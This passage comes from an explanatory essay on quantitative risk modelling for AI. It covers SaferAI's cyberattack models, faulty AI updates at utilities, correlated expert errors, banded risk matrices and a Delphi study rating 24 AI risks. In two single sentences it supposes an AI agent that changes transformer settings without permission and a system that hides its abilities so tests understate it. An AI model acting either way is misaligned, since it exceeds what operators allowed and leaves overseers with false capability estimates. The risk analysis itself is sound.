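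AI systems available in late 2025 increased the expected annual damage in seven of the nine models. Expected damage fell in the other two, ransomware against large companies and state espionage, but part of this fall seems to be an artefact of the language model's tendency to give narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline. For example, if the baseline for an attack is a 90% chance of $1 million in damage and a 10% chance of $50 million, the average is $5.9 million. A narrow, symmetrical range around $1 million averages $1 million, so AI would appear to cut the damage by more than 80% even if it changed nothing. Anyone who copies the method should compare the shapes of the two distributions before comparing their averages.

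The researchers call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### What changes when nobody is attacking

Touzet and colleagues explain that threat modelling, the branch of risk modelling used in most work on cyberattacks, usually assumes an adversary who intends harm. An AI failure has no adversary, so the analyst has to replace several of SaferAI's inputs.

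| Input | Cyberattack | Faulty AI update at a utility |
|---|---|---|
| How often it starts | Attackers × attempts per year | Updates per year × share with a serious fault |
| What has to happen next | The attacker gets past every defence | Every safeguard misses the fault |
| Baseline | Attackers without AI | The older program or the staff that the AI tool replaced |
| Indicator | Hardest hacking task that AI can do | Forecast errors, rejected recommendations, results of drills |
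| Harm | Damage per successful attack | Losses from the inoperability model |

The baseline needs the most thought. Murray and colleagues note that loss-of-control scenarios have no baseline in the usual sense, because there is no version of the event without AI. For an AI forecasting tool, the baseline is the program it replaced. Suppose the older program caused a serious power shortage once in 20 years and the AI tool causes one once in 30. The AI tool has made the region safer, even though an incident database would list all its shortages as AI failures. An analyst estimating the total loss from AI failures needs the AI tool's rate, while a manager deciding whether to keep the tool needs the difference between the two rates. An agent that changes transformer settings without permission is closer to the loss-of-control case, because the spreadsheet it replaced could not have done that.

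Capability benchmarks are also a poor indicator of accidents. In SaferAI's questions, an AI system can "do" a task if it succeeds more than nine times out of ten. That is reliable enough for an attacker, who can usually try again, but a pumping tool that was badly wrong one day in ten would be useless. Greater capability may also either lower or raise the risk. A better forecasting tool makes fewer mistakes, but the company may respond by checking it less and giving it more control.

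Faulty updates also differ from attacks in timing. Suppose 50 utilities use one vendor's tool, and the vendor releases a seriously faulty update once in ten years. The utilities would average five failures a year (50 × 0.1), but all 50 failures would happen at once, in one year out of the ten.

SaferAI doesn't claim that its method works for diffuse risks that cascade through society over time, such as disruption of the labour market. A blackout spreads much faster and is easier to measure, so this limitation may not apply to it. Even so, it seems wise to use the method only up to the first loss of service and to use the inoperability model to calculate the cascade that follows.

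### One faulty update in three factors

The three-sector example began with an AI failure that cut electricity by 0.30. To estimate how often this might happen, suppose it happens only if an update is seriously faulty, the fault is not stopped before it affects control decisions, and manual fallback fails. The analyst asks for the probability of each step, assuming the previous one has happened. The ranges below are invented, and each is meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true value.

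| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously faulty updates per year | 0.1 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Chance that the fault reaches control decisions | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.5 |
| Chance that fallback then fails | 0.02 | 0.063 | 0.2 |
| Failures per year if errors are independent | 0.00043 | 0.0032 | 0.023 |
| Failures per year if errors move together | 0.0001 | 0.0032 | 0.1 |

The middle estimate is one failure in about 300 years. Each factor's range is tenfold, and each follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If the errors in the three factors are independent, they partly cancel out, and the range of the product is

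10^√(1² + 1² + 1²) = 10^√3 ≈ 54

or 54-fold, from about one failure in 2,300 years to one in 43. If the errors move together, nothing cancels out. The range is then 10³, or 1,000-fold, from one in 10,000 years to one in 10.

Errors in these estimates can easily be correlated. An expert who thinks too highly of the vendor will probably underestimate both the number of faulty updates and the chance that testing misses them. A utility that has cut its engineering staff may have both weaker checks and weaker fallback. Murray and colleagues describe a similar problem with their own inputs. If tests of AI systems understate what the systems can do, perhaps because a system hides its abilities, every estimate based on those tests will be too low.

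This affects the expected loss as well as the range. The expected loss depends on the average failure frequency, which is higher than the middle estimate because the distribution has a long upper tail. In the three-sector example, the electricity lost during recovery cost $2.6 billion, so the middle estimate would give a loss of about $8 million a year. From the same expert answers, the average is about one failure in 150 years, or $17 million a year, if errors are independent. If errors move together, it is about one in 40 years, or $67 million a year, even after capping every probability at 1.

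SaferAI deals with part of this problem by taking all the factors from one expert at a time. Suppose an optimist gives the three low values and a pessimist gives the three high ones. This method produces either one failure in 10,000 years or one in 10, which averages to one in 20. If the analyst instead chose an expert at random for each factor, the average would fall to one in 60, because many combinations would mix the optimist's values with the pessimist's. SaferAI's method can't correct an error that all the experts share.

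The product also covers only one path to failure. A fault could arise without an update, for example through model drift, or the update could damage the fallback system directly. SaferAI's calculations make no allowance for unlisted paths, to keep the models simple. An analyst who does the same will underestimate the total.

Splitting the event up helps because some factors are much easier to study than others. The vendor has records of its faulty updates, and engineers can trace which control decisions depend on the tool's output. Drills can test fallback, but it takes many drills to learn much about rare failures. Twenty drills without a failure would put a 95% upper bound of about 14% on the chance that fallback fails, not much below the 20% in the table. Sixty would lower the bound to 5%, provided that a real failure is no harder to handle than the drills.

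### Bands instead of exact probabilities

According to Murray and colleagues, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto and colleagues, 2025) places severity and likelihood in bands that span orders of magnitude, rather than giving exact figures, and combines them in a risk matrix with ten levels. For likelihood, it suggests multiplying three probabilities: that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that harm follows. For an accident, the analyst would have to replace the second with the probability that the AI system fails in use.

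In the framework that Jackson, Wisakanto and colleagues describe, assessors find hazards by working through a list of the system's capabilities, knowledge and access to other systems. They trace paths between these and possible harms, working both forward from the list and backward from the harms. They also consider separately what could go wrong because the system is competent and because it is incompetent. This suits infrastructure better than a method built around attackers, because harm can come from a forecasting tool that forecasts badly or an agent that competently does the wrong task. SaferAI's researchers object that a search this thorough can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios.

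Bands reflect how little anyone knows, and experts can choose one quickly. But bands also discard information. Suppose each band covers a factor of ten, such as one failure every 100 to 1,000 years. In the faulty-update example, the 54-fold and 1,000-fold ranges cover the same three bands, so a reader couldn't tell them apart, although the expected loss is four times higher in one than in the other. Bands are good enough for deciding which of 30 AI tools to examine first, but an insurer setting a premium would need a more precise estimate.

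### The Delphi study of 24 AI risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used a much larger panel to rate AI risks across society as a whole. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of them completed every round. The study covered 24 kinds of risk, but experts rated severity only for those they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

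For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or comparable damage to something less tangible, such as democracy. The experts did this once assuming that organisations and governments continue as they are, and once assuming that these bodies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

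| Risk | Chance of catastrophe if nothing changes | With practical efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

If nothing changes, 18 of the 24 risks have an estimated chance of at least 10% of causing a catastrophe. With practical efforts to reduce them, five remain above 10%, and all 24 remain at 5% or more.

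These percentages are easy to misuse because the risks overlap heavily. An AI-enabled cyberattack, for example, could count under several of them. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, but Saeri and colleagues stress that they did not estimate a combined probability. The threshold for a catastrophe also excludes most events in an infrastructure estimate. The $2.6 billion outage in the three-sector example would fall one level lower, as "severe".

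The experts also rated how vulnerable 14 sectors were to each risk, on a scale from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable. These ratings do not measure where cascading failures would start or do the most damage.

The experts judged how exposed each sector was to AI risks and how much harm it would suffer, but not how much harm it would pass on to other sectors. Suppose the water company in the three-sector example uses no AI. An expert could fairly rate its vulnerability to AI failures as 1, yet it loses 0.150 of its output when the power company's AI tool fails. Unlike a dependency coefficient, a vulnerability rating doesn't specify a pair of sectors or the length of an outage.

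The ranking also has little to do with outages. The information sector got some of its highest ratings for disinformation and loss of privacy, neither of which causes an outage. Finance scored highly for fraud as well as for failures of AI systems. The ranking averages all 24 risks, so a sector could come near the top without being especially likely to stop working. An analyst also can't convert the ratings into coefficients, since a 4 doesn't mean twice as much lost output as a 2. The ratings for individual risks could still help an analyst decide which companies to interview first.

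### The dispute over publishing numbers

It is debatable whether anyone should publish figures this uncertain. One objection is that a figure such as 21.5% suggests false precision, because it is the average opinion of a self-selected group about loosely defined events rather than a measurement. Saeri and colleagues give it a margin of about five percentage points either way, which reflects how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts. The margin would be just as narrow if the experts were all wrong in the same direction. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that small changes to their definitions could push some risks above or below 10%.

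Defenders reply that numbers expose disagreements that vague words hide. Two engineers might both expect about one serious failure in 300 years, or 0.0032 a year, and both call the risk "low". The first uses the middle values in the faulty-update example. The second thinks faulty updates are ten times rarer, at 0.032 a year, but that half of them reach control decisions and a fifth of those defeat the fallback. The first therefore has more reason to want better testing from the vendor, while the second has more reason to want more practice at running the service by hand. They would discover this difference only by writing down the factors.

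That is a good argument for writing down the factors, but a weaker one for publishing the total. A reader who sees only "0.0032 a year" can't tell what the engineers disagree on, and may well repeat the figure without its range.

A more damaging objection is that nobody has shown that these experts are good at estimating such probabilities. SaferAI gave its nine experts simple calibration exercises but weighted them all equally. The Delphi study also averaged its panel's answers, without weighting experts by their performance on questions with known answers. Saeri and colleagues cite research in which specialists often gave much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than forecasters with good records did. They add that their results are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms, but this is not very reassuring, because every probability from 2% to 100% is within an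 order of magnitude of 20%.

SaferAI's researchers want to test their models by publishing predictions before experiments that measure how much AI helps attackers. A utility's drills could serve the same purpose more cheaply.

One argument for asking about the whole event directly is that, as Murray and colleagues concede, experts who judge a broad outcome can draw on knowledge of paths that nobody has listed. Another is that experts who estimate many narrow steps may each imagine a different mechanism, so the combined figure may not describe any event that could happen. The analyst can ask for both kinds of estimate and discuss any large difference with the experts. If their direct estimate is one failure in 30 years and the product of their factors is one in 300 years, they have probably left out a path or misjudged a step.

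Experts' estimates go out of date because AI systems change faster than panels can meet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, solved about 20% of the Cybench tasks, and by October Claude Sonnet 4.5 was solving more than half. Eliciting estimates for a single risk model can take each expert up to a month of part-time work. SaferAI therefore has its experts estimate the risk at each level of capability, so when a new AI system appears, the analyst only has to look up its benchmark score. These estimates stay usable for longer than a one-off forecast, but only until AI systems can do every task on the benchmark. The rest of the risk model goes out of date too. Murray and colleagues give the example of the Cl0p ransomware group, which used to encrypt its victims' data as well as steal it but now increasingly just steals it.

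A utility's estimates about its own AI tools can also go out of date. An estimate of how often fallback fails may be sound in January but useless by June if the utility has since let its AI tool control the pumps directly or lost the two people who knew the old procedure. Such an estimate should list the changes that would invalidate it.

After a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on what good AI risk modelling looks like. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires "state of the art" methods without defining them. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that most AI risk management standards predate general-purpose systems and address AI built for narrow tasks. This gap matters less for a small forecasting model, the kind of system those standards were written for, than for an agent built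 on a language model.

Some of these problems need more data, while others come from disagreements about concepts or from a lack of institutions to do the work. Jackson and colleagues therefore recommend combining quantitative models with independent evaluation, and creating institutions that can keep the models up to date. They include the developers of both SaferAI's method and the banded one, so their paper isn't a neutral assessment of quantification, but they openly acknowledge how much remains unsettled.

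When the probabilities are too uncertain to rely on, a company can sometimes do without them. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, combine estimated probabilities with firm guarantees against events the industry considers unacceptable. A water company could fit a mechanical limit that stops any software from emptying a tank below a safe level. It could tell that the limit was worth having without knowing whether the AI tool fails once in 40 years or once in 400.

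Jackson and colleagues also recommend tiered disclosure, in which different audiences see different amounts of detail. This would suit infrastructure particularly well because operators have reasons for secrecy. A utility could publish the overall range and its main assumptions, and give the individual factors only to the regulator and an independent reviewer.
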